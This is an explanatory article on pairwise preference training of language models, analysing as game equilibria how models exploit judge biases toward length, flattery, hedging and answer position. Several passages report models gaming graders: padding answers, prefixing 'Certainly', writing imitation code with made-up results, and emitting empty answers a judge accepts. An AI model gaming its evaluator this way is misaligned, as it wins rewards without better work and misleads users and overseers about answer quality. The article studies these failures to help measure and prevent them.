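# Length, flattery and hedging as equilibrium strategies in pairwise preference games

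## What is a pairwise preference game, and what does it mean to exploit its judge?

In a pairwise preference game, two players each answer the same prompt, a judge compares the answers, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, run contests of this kind late in training, once a model can write fluent text. Training makes answers like the winner more likely, so the model moves towards whatever the judge prefers. Judges are known to favour long answers, agreement and some kinds of vagueness, and a model can exploit these weaknesses to win without answering any better. Game theory describes where such a contest settles, which is at an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its own behaviour.

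### A short answer against a padded one

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with two responses to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One reads, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other makes the same three points in four times as many words, bringing in jogging, cycling, "muscular fortification through resistance training" and cortisol levels.

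They took 100 questions that people had asked chatbots on a public comparison site. They had GPT-4o lengthen an answer to each without changing anything else, then shorten the long version again, so that both texts in a pair had been rewritten. Four reward models (judges that give each answer a numerical score) ranked the longer text higher in 60.1% of cases. People, voting in groups of three, preferred it in 33.7%. With samples this small, either figure could be off by several points, but they fall on opposite sides of 50%, which is enough for the example. Below, 0.601 stands for the probability that the judge prefers the padded answer to the short one.

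### Judges that score and judges that compare

The judge can be a person, a model trained on people's choices, or a general language model asked to judge the two answers. The kind of judge matters less for the theory than whether it scores each answer separately or compares them directly.

A scoring judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a number, s. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings, turns two such scores into a probability:

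P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give one half, and the padded answer's 60.1% corresponds to a lead of about 0.41. Training a model on scores requires no opponent, because the objective is to raise the average score of the model's own answers.

A comparing judge sees both answers at once, and the model trains on how often its answers win. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) draws several attempts from one model, has the judge compare them in pairs, and rewards each attempt with the share of comparisons it wins. Its experiments used simulated control tasks, but language-model developers do much the same. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that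 ranks its own answers through pairwise comparisons. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, both wrote the answers and scored them in pairs from 0 to 10, and the average over all pairs became the reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, has a judge compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, so the opponent never adapts, and converts the result into a Bradley-Terry win rate.

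Scores cannot express every pattern of preference. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and three equally common types of people. One type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. A person drawn at random then prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, each with probability two thirds. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because answer 2 would have to score higher than itself.

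Even when the judge's preferences don't run in circles, a model can have a higher average score than another and a lower win rate. Suppose all the opponent's answers score 0. A model whose answers always score 1 wins 73% of its comparisons. A model that scores 6 on half its answers and −2 on the rest has twice the average score but wins only 56%, because a large lead still counts as only one win. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues on related grounds that win rate is the only evaluation based on preference data alone. Average score matches a win rate only if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then only after a transformation that gives large leads extra weight.

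### The policy and what holds it in place

A policy is a model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Before preference training, for example, a model might answer the exercise question briefly with probability 0.8 and pad its answer with probability 0.2. This starting policy is called the reference policy. Developers have reason to keep the trained model close to it, because the judge may be less accurate on text unlike its training data and because they may already know the reference policy is safe.

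The usual way to keep a policy close to the reference policy is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the two move apart. The KL distance is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The penalty is this distance multiplied by a strength, tau. The reference policy above pads with probability 0.2, so a policy that always pads is at a distance of log(1/0.2), or 1.61. Against an opponent that always answers briefly, switching from the reference policy to constant padding raises the win rate from 0.520 to 0.601, a gain of 0.081. With tau at 0.1, the penalty is 0.161, which outweighs the gain from the full switch. With tau at 0.001, the penalty is 0.0016 and has little effect. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives 0.001 as the coefficient on its KL term in the final stage of reinforcement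 learning, though the effect of a given coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

In the game that Munos and colleagues define, each player chooses a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers an answer drawn from its policy to one drawn from the opponent's. The two payoffs sum to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is also symmetric. If the players swap policies, they swap payoffs, so neither role has an advantage.

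When the only choices are the short and the padded answer, the whole game fits in a small table. Each cell shows the player's payoff, and the opponent receives the rest.

| | Opponent answers briefly | Opponent pads |
|---|---|---|
| Player answers briefly | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| Player pads | 0.601 | 0.500 |

A best response is the answer or policy with the highest win rate against a given opponent. Padding is the best response to a brief opponent, with a win rate of 0.601 compared with 0.500 for answering briefly. It is also the best response to an opponent who pads, where the win rates are 0.500 and 0.399. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only its own policy, and the only one in this game is for both players to pad. If both answered briefly, either could raise its win rate by 0.101 by switching to padding.

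With human voters as the judge and the same players and options, the padded answer has a win rate of only 0.337 against the short one, so the equilibrium changes to both players answering briefly. Each player's win rate is exactly one half in both equilibria, so the players are no worse off in the padded one, but the user who has to read the result is.

In some games, no single answer is an equilibrium. In the circle of three answers, each answer loses to one of the others, and the equilibrium is a policy that gives each a probability of one third. With the KL penalty, each player's payoff falls by tau times its own KL divergence from the reference policy and rises by tau times the opponent's, so the two payoffs still sum to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium.

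The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the equilibrium policy as the aligned one, because without the penalty it wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative. The constant padder in the table also meets that standard, scoring 0.601 against brevity and 0.500 against its copy. The guarantee covers wins against rival policies, so it is only as good as the judge that decides those wins.

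### Why the win rate in self-play stands still

Self-play is training in which a model's answers compete with answers from itself or from earlier versions of itself. Swamy and colleagues prove that, because the game is symmetric, a single learner can train against its own current policy without a second model, and the average of its successive policies approaches an equilibrium.

The same symmetry makes a policy's win rate against itself useless as a measure of progress, because it is one half for any policy and any judge. When two answers come from the same policy, each is equally likely to beat the other, and the two probabilities sum to one.

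Training can still change the model, because individual answers do better or worse than the average. Under the policy that pads one time in five, a padded answer wins 0.581 of its comparisons with the model's own output and a short one wins 0.480. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 0.500. Training increases the share of padded answers until the model pads every time, and the average stays at 0.500 throughout. A developer who watched only the average would see no change while the model moved to answers that the human voters liked less.

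Munos and colleagues used a large language model, PaLM 2, to judge fourteen text-summarising models against one another. Every model scores 0.500 against itself, even the one they trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which beat the model it started from 99% of the time. A model's win rate against itself therefore doesn't show whether it has improved. Researchers who train programs on conventional games work around this problem by using other measures. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) uses a grid of results against earlier and later versions to check for progress, and *PyTAG* (2024), on tabletop games, reports several other measures because win rates in self-play are mostly near 50%.

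Playing against older versions is a weaker remedy for language models than for board-game programs, where the rules determine the winner and beating an older version shows better play. In a preference game a judge picks the winner, so a newer model can beat an older one by becoming more persuasive. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy on school mathematics stayed near 0.20.

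### What counts as an exploit

A judge exploit is a change that raises an answer's win rate with the judge without improving the answer. Identifying one requires measuring both what the judge rewards and what the designer wants. Padding counts as an exploit in the example because the reward models favour it but the human voters do not.

The designer's standard is the harder one to measure. Human votes are a convenient substitute, but human judges have weaknesses too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to agree more with the user's opinion, prompted language models chose the agreeable version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. A designer who cares about accuracy might consider even the human rate too high.

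*Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by building pairs whose right verdict is a tie, such as one answer shown twice, or an answer beside an expanded version of itself. Any consistent preference on such pairs is bias. The score is the share of verdicts for the suspect version minus the share against it, so a judge that picks the longer text 60% of the time, the shorter 30%, and otherwise calls a tie has a length bias of 0.3. The method works well when the right verdict is clearly a tie. It is less useful when a change improves an answer slightly but makes the judge much more likely to pick it, and much real lengthening is probably like this.

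A player exploits a judge by taking advantage of the judge's biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models may learn to do this instead of improving their answers. A player can do it only if its own choice of words can trigger the bias.

### Four weaknesses

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer, regardless of what the extra words add. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages. When human annotators saw a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* includes a penalty meant to keep answers from growing longer.

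Sycophancy, or flattery, means agreeing with or praising the user when doing so is inaccurate. The judging rules for Kimi K2 forbid answers that open by complimenting the user or the question.

Hedging means qualifying a claim ("this may not be accurate") or, more loosely, making it vague enough to be hard to fault. Its effect depends on the judge. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose vague answers about 61% of the time, while the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that its rules may favour confident answers where caution would be right.

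Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown last, whatever its content. On average, judges in *PRIMEAPE* leaned towards the first answer in every language, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favours the second and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close to neutral.

A player can make its answer longer or more flattering, but it ordinarily cannot choose the slot in which the judge sees it. If the order is random, each player gets the favoured slot half the time, so even a large position bias need not give any policy an edge. A small bias that players can act on, such as the 0.101 for padding, can decide the whole game. The question is which of these weaknesses players still exploit in stable play and which average out.

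## When is an exploit an equilibrium, and when is it only noise?

A weakness in the judge can average out or shape the equilibrium, depending largely on whether the judge errs at random, consistently favours some feature, or has circular preferences. Published theorems are cited below by author, and the other derivations are original calculations from the definitions.

### A judge that errs at random

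Suppose a judge compares two answers and then, with probability e, reports the opposite of its verdict. Let P be the probability that the first answer wins without such flips. With flips, it wins if it would have won and the verdict stands, or if it would have lost and the verdict flips:

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

When e is below 0.5, the new payoff is the old one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This doesn't change which of two policies does better against a given opponent, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same, and random noise neither creates nor removes an exploit. With e at 0.2, the padded answer's win rate against the short one falls from 0.601 to 0.561, and both players still pad. With the human voters as judge, that win rate rises from 0.337 to 0.402, and both players still answer briefly. At e = 0.5, every verdict is a coin toss and all policies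 do equally well, and above 0.5 the judge's preferences reverse.

The factor 1 − 2e has a counterpart in training on problems with checkable answers, where a grader marks one answer at a time as right or wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that draws several answers to a prompt and reinforces those graded above the group's average. They define J as 1 minus the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones, so J is 1 − 2e when both rates equal e. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive and falls towards zero when J is negative. For a given sign of J, the amount of noise changes only the speed. Their experiments with a small model on Python tasks showed the same reversal at J = 0.

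Noise can do more harm in real training than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test after training with the grades reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with clean grades. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters reversed 30%, where the theory predicts only slower progress. Gupta and Joshi also found that noise can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies.

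Label flips at rate e shrink every difference in win rate by the factor 1 − 2e but leave the KL penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty's weight, tau, by 1 − 2e. When e is 0.2, a tau of 0.1 acts like a tau of 0.167. The trained model therefore stays closer to the reference policy, which limits both improvements and exploits.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more damage from noise. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a measurable loss even at 20 to 30%. But according to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in that study were the model's own wrong answers. Such labels reward mistakes the model already tends to make, so they are a poor test of what random flips do.

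### Errors that a player can search for

A trained judge tends to repeat its mistakes when it sees the same answers again. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among equally correct answers, it occurs regardless of what the question or answer looks like, and systematic if it depends on such features, for instance a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the judge's error rate can change as the model trains.

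A player can gain by searching for answers that the judge overrates, even if the judge has no bias on average. Suppose many answers are equally good, and the judge's score for each is off by a fixed amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. A player that tries 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score gains 0.46 on average, and a lead of that size wins 61% of comparisons with an answer that the judge scores correctly. With 100 tries, the lead is 0.75 and the win rate is 68%. With 1,000, the lead is 0.97 and the win rate is 73%. If the judge instead drew a new error for every comparison, the chosen answer would have no advantage in later comparisons.

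Reinforcement learning performs this kind of search. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered a perfect grader so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly correct working, and its accuracy stalled at about 64%, against 86% under the perfect grader. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. A grader that wrongly rejected a common format only delayed learning, because the model stopped using it.

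The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, and collapse was possible even when that rate was very low. Some systematic errors also weren't worth exploiting. Gupta and Joshi point to a version in which the grader accepted the trigger only half the time, and the model didn't use it because the gain was too small compared with solving the problem. In self-play, the errors can also be harder to spot than a keyword. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes them as errors of meaning, which persist even when the judge is prompted to recompute the solution.

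### When a bias pays

Now take a Bradley-Terry judge whose score for an answer is its quality plus a bonus for some feature:

score = quality + bonus

The probability of winning rises with the lead in score. Whatever the opponent answers, the top-scoring answer has the largest lead. It is therefore a best response to every opposing answer, and to every opposing policy, since a policy is a mixture of answers. If a single answer has the top score, the only equilibrium is for both players to give it every time.

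Suppose padding earns an answer a bonus of 0.6 but lowers its quality by 0.2. The padded answer leads the plain one by 0.4 and wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 59.9%, of their comparisons. That is close to the 60.1% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, although the split into 0.6 and 0.2 is invented for illustration. If the judge scored quality alone, the padded answer would trail by 0.2 and win 45.0%. Padding is the equilibrium here because the bonus exceeds the loss in quality.

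Without a KL penalty, the size of the surplus doesn't matter. If the bonus were 0.21, the padded answer would win only 50.2% of the time, but both players would still pad every answer. At 0.19, neither would ever pad. If a feature doesn't lower quality, even a tiny bonus puts it in every answer. If bonuses and quality losses add up across features, a player can decide on each feature separately and will use every one whose bonus exceeds its quality loss, so the equilibrium answer may be both long and flattering.

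The argument assumes that players can choose any policy. Munos and colleagues give an example in which they can't. Three answers score 0, log 2 (0.69) and log 9 (2.20), so the last is the best response to any policy. But a player that uses the best answer must also use the worst one twice as often, perhaps because the same writing habit produces both. This mixture of best and worst answers has a higher average score than the middle answer, 0.73 against 0.69, but the middle answer wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the mixture. An exploit that a model can't produce reliably may therefore lose the game even if its best instances would win.

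### How much padding the KL penalty allows

With the penalty, a player weighs each answer's win rate against the cost of leaving the reference policy. At the player's best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. For this to hold, the win rate minus tau times log(new probability / reference probability) has to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives the reference probability times exp(win rate / tau), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, so

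π\*(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp( P(y beats π\*) / tau )

where μ is the reference policy and π\* the equilibrium policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the same condition in logarithms. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for players who choose better options more often without always choosing the best.

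Because π\* appears on both sides, the formula usually has to be solved by repeated approximation. With only two answers the solution is simple, because the padded answer's win rate is 0.099 higher than the plain answer's whatever mixture the opponent plays. If the opponent answers plainly, the padded answer wins at a rate of 0.599 and the plain answer at 0.500. If the opponent pads, the rates are 0.500 and 0.401. The odds of padding are therefore the reference odds times exp(0.099 / tau).

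| Tau | Factor on the odds of padding | Equilibrium share, starting from 20% | Equilibrium share, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% | 0.011% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.027% |
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 64% | 0.072% |
| 0.01 | about 19,000 | 99.98% | 66% |

At a tau of 0.1, the penalty outweighs the gain from a full switch to padding but not from a partial one, and the model settles at padding 40% of its answers. At 0.01, the penalty hardly restrains a model that already pads one answer in five, and even padding that starts at one answer in 10,000 grows to two thirds of the output. The size of the surplus in score, which is irrelevant without a penalty, matters when there is one. With the bonus at 0.21 instead of 0.6, the difference in win rate is 0.0025, and the odds of padding rise by only 28% even at a tau of 0.01.

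Randomly flipping verdicts shrinks the difference too. With a fifth of verdicts flipped, the factor at a tau of 0.1 falls from 2.7 to 1.8, and the padding share falls from 40% to 31%. At a tau of 0.01, the share is still 99%, so noise gives little protection against strong optimisation.

An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues find the same barrier in GRPO, which can't reinforce an answer the model never produces.

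### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge whose preferences can't be reduced to scores may have no favourite answer. Suppose a long answer beats a plain one, a flattering answer beats a long one, and a plain answer beats a flattering one, each 60% of the time. The table gives the win rate of the answer in each row.

| | Against plain | Against long | Against flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
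| Long | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

As in the earlier circle of three answers, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against that mixture, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The equilibrium still reflects the judge's weaknesses, since two answers in three are long or flattering, but neither exploit displaces the other answers.

When the margins differ, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the judge's liking for length grows, so that long beats plain 80% of the time while the other two win rates stay at 60%. The share of flattering answers then rises to 60%, and the long and plain shares fall to 20% each. A stronger length bias thus produces more flattery and fewer long answers, because flattering answers beat long ones.

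Uneven noise can also shift the mixture. In the original table, flipping a quarter of the verdicts between long and flattering answers, and no others, lowers the plain answer's share from a third to a fifth. A mixed equilibrium stays the same only if noise affects every comparison equally.

The earlier circle came from people who were indifferent about most pairs. Munos and colleagues show that one can also arise when each person consistently ranks all three answers. One person might rank flattering over long over plain, another plain over flattering over long, and the last long over plain over flattering, so that two of the three agree with each preference in the present circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three labellers and mild assumptions about them, the probability of at least one such circle approaches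 1 as the number of answers grows. These circles don't necessarily affect the equilibrium, because a circle among poor answers is irrelevant if a better answer beats them all.

A circle among trained models is weaker evidence still. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three policies each draw a number at random, the first from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The judge always prefers the higher number, so its own preferences contain no circle. Yet the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. A player free to choose any number would answer 9 every time.

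### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats each other answer more than half the time. The padded answer is the judge's Condorcet winner in the padding example, but the circle has no Condorcet winner.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask how far one can distort the payoff before the game stops selecting the Condorcet winner. They replace the win probability P with a function f(P) and assume that no two answers tie. The Condorcet winner remains the unique equilibrium choice if and only if f(P) < f(1/2) for every P below 1/2 and f(P) ≥ f(1/2) for every P above 1/2. The function f(P) = e + (1 − 2e)P meets this condition whenever e is below 1/2.

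The theorem also covers a learned judge that gets the percentages wrong, as long as it picks the majority winner in each comparison. If it puts an answer's win rate at 51% when people prefer that answer 90% of the time, the equilibrium is still people's favourite answer. A bias moves the equilibrium away from the best answer only if it pushes one of that answer's comparisons across the 50% line. The padding bonus does this by raising the padded answer's win rate against the plain one from 45.0% to 59.9%. A bonus of 0.1 would raise it only to 47.5%, so the plain answer would remain the equilibrium.

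For games without a Condorcet winner, Shi and colleagues use the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside it. In the example, the long, plain and flattering answers beat one another in a circle, so together they form the Smith set. If the players could also give an off-topic answer that lost to all three, it would fall outside the set, and no equilibrium would use it. If they could give a well-sourced answer that beat all three, it would be the Condorcet winner, and in equilibrium they would always give it.

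The equilibrium is guaranteed to stay inside the Smith set only if the game meets the condition for Condorcet winners and is also symmetric, meaning that an answer's payoff and its opponent's always add up to the same total. The theorem assumes that the payoff doesn't jump at a win probability of one half. Under the same conditions, the equilibrium mixes several answers whenever the Smith set has more than one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee symmetry, because the probabilities they give for A beating B and for B beating A may not sum to one.

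If a judge prefers padding 60% of the time, the model pads 100% of the time at the equilibrium of the unpenalised game, so the equilibrium doesn't reflect how strong the preference is. One might want the model to pad 60% of the time instead. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can produce such proportional shares in general as the unique equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible answers could, but for a language model that number is unknown and enormous.

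### What "stable" means

An equilibrium is strict if any change of policy lowers the win rate of the player who makes it. Mutual padding is strict, since a player that goes back to plain answers drops from 50% to 40.1%. The even mixture in the circle isn't strict, because every policy wins exactly 50% against it, so a player can drift away without lowering its win rate until the opponent adapts. For example, if the player drifts to giving plain answers half the time and using the other two policies a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always gives long answers wins 52.5%.

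With the KL penalty, the formula gives exactly one best response to any opponent, so the penalised equilibrium is always strict. Munos and colleagues proved that it is also unique. In the circle, with a tau of 0.1 and a reference policy of 80% plain, 10% long and 10% flattering answers, the equilibrium is about 73% plain, 21% long and 6% flattering. Flattery falls below its share in the reference policy because plain answers, which beat it, are still common. Without the penalty, ties can produce many equilibria. For example, if the judge scores two phrasings of the same exploit equally, an equilibrium can use either phrasing or any mixture of the two.

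Stability also depends on whether training reaches the equilibrium. A strict equilibrium like mutual padding is easy to reach, because padding is the better answer at every stage. In the circle, a learner that always switched to the best response would keep cycling from plain to long to flattering and back to plain. Its average over time would approach the even mixture, but its latest policy would always be a single answer. Developers release a single model, usually a late one, so a guarantee about the average may not describe what users get. Cai and colleagues sort training methods by whether the average policy or the last policy converges, and consider convergence of the last policy more desirable.

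Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy produced by their method, Nash-MD, converges to the equilibrium. In Nash-MD, the model plays against a blend of its current policy and the reference policy. After T steps, the current policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (tau² (T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps when tau is 0.1, and after about 800,000 when tau is 0.01. It is a worst-case bound for a policy stored as a table of answers, and a neural network may behave differently.

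Cai and colleagues measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. In the game without a penalty, this is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against a policy, minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. In the padding game, a policy that always answers plainly has a gap of 0.599 − 0.401, or 0.198. A policy that always pads has a gap of zero, so a low gap is not evidence of good answers.

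### What an experimenter should see

If an exploit is an equilibrium, it should recur across training runs that differ only in their random seeds, whereas drift caused by noise would go in different directions. But a run can also miss an equilibrium because the model never finds the exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against seven judges that graded single answers to mathematics problems. In most runs, they first taught the model to give 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", at varying rates. Exploits took hold in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest product of starting frequency and acceptance by the judge. The one with the highest acceptance came first in only 6. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer was often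 the only one in its group to earn a reward. Runs are therefore comparable only if they use the same prompts and the exploits have similar starting frequencies.

An equilibrium exploit should also persist as training continues against the same judge. The first exploit to appear may not last. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, including some later ones with only two seeded patterns, a second exploit took hold after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often each time. In another run, the more acceptable pattern had already vanished from the model's answers, and the first exploit remained. An exploit's early success thus depends heavily on how often it appears in the model's answers, while its lasting success depends on how the judge treats it once it is common. When exploits beat one another in a circle, an exploit can persist by fading and returning while its long-run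 average holds steady.

The exploit should also vanish when an unbiased judge replaces the biased one and nothing else changes. In the padding game, a judge that scores only quality puts padding at a 0.05 disadvantage in win rate. At a tau of 0.01, padding's equilibrium share is then about 0.2%, down from 20% in the reference policy. If the model keeps padding under this judge, something else is the cause, perhaps the training method. By contrast, adding random flips to the biased judge's choices should weaken or slow the exploit without reversing its direction.

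Finally, the exploit should beat the plain answer. To test this, the experimenter writes plain versions of the trained model's answers and has the original judge compare each pair in random order. In the padding game, the plain versions should win about 40% of the time, and 400 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from an even split. Detecting a surplus of only 0.01 in score would take about 160,000 comparisons, although without a penalty a surplus that small leads to the same equilibrium. When preferences form a circle, the plain answer loses to the long one but wins half the time against the full mixture, so the experimenter has to test it against each kind of answer separately.

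## Why do answers grow longer in self-play, and where does the growth stop?

A player can always make an answer a little longer. If an answer slightly longer than the model's usual output wins slightly more than half its comparisons, training makes answers of that length more common, and later answers have to beat them. Growth stops when an extra sentence lowers the judge's score as much as it raises it. That point depends on the judge, and judges' preferences about length have changed considerably since 2024.

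### How much people favour length

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant. Visitors then asked questions and voted between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

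These figures probably overstate the effect of length itself, because the weaker assistants often wrote very little. The lowest-rated one's median answer was 473 characters long, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150. When Huang and colleagues adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, the effect of length was too small to distinguish from zero. In a second round of voting, on retrained models, the effect was clearly positive.

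Length had a modest effect in a much larger sample. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. After adjustment for the model, formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 52% win rate. Bold text and varied vocabulary had larger effects.

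Length mattered more in the 2023 ratings reanalysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Nearly 1,400 people had scored answers from 1 to 100, and length had the strongest link with the score of any text feature in the analysis, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one often added something useful. People who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight, which suggests that part of the preference is personal taste.

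In all three datasets, the longer answers also differed in content. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only the padding, people usually preferred the shorter version. Much of what people reward in long answers therefore seems to be their content.

### Model judges disagree about padding

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) is the newest test of model judges. It used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer with redundant phrases, and the judges, who were told to ignore length, compared the pair. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 the padding changed, after subtracting those that change when a judge sees the same prompt twice.

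| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 |

A judge that rewards padding changes its verdict more often when the worse answer is padded than when the better one is, and a judge that penalises padding does the opposite. By this test, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding and the five judges from 2026 penalise it. The small numbers in the middle column don't rule out a slight preference for length, because the newer judges picked the clearer answer at least 94% of the time without padding, and a slight preference for length can't overturn such a strong preference for clarity. The right-hand column is firmer evidence of a penalty. That penalty may not be a bias, since redundancy makes an answer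 less clear and the better answer was better because it was clearer.

Slightly older judges differ in the direction of their length bias. On 50 pairs of an answer and its expanded version, about 2.8 times as long, *Judging the Judges* reports a bias of +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, chance could explain the two negative values but not the large positive ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on a common set of chat questions, but it used one set of judging instructions and warns against generalising. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of answers about images are still vulnerable to padding, even more than to the order of the answers.

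Reward models matter more for training, since they often supply the training signal. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either about 171 or about 477 words. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was short, which is about chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was long. It was rewarding length and had little ability to recognise a correct solution.

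The four newer reward models had the opposite bias. One of them picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when that answer was concise and only 56.2% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the old preference for length from the training data went too far. With such a judge, padding makes an answer less likely to win, and a short wrong answer can beat a long correct one. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a year earlier favoured padded answers, so a developer has to measure the direction of the bias for each judge and type of question.

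### Information and desirability

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge perceives into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts an answer, given its correctness, consistency and tone, and it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. Their assumption is

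quality ∝ desirability + information mass

In two experiments, GPT-4 answered 805 everyday instructions in various styles and judged each version against its ordinary answer. The first experiment varied the answers' desirability while keeping their information mass about the same. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the ordinary ones, as did contradictory and abusive answers. In the second experiment, the instructions asked only for more or less detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

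Extra words therefore helped with this judge when they looked informative, while plain repetition hurt. But conditional entropy also rises when an answer adds new text that the reader doesn't want. In one example, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred an answer about a third as long.

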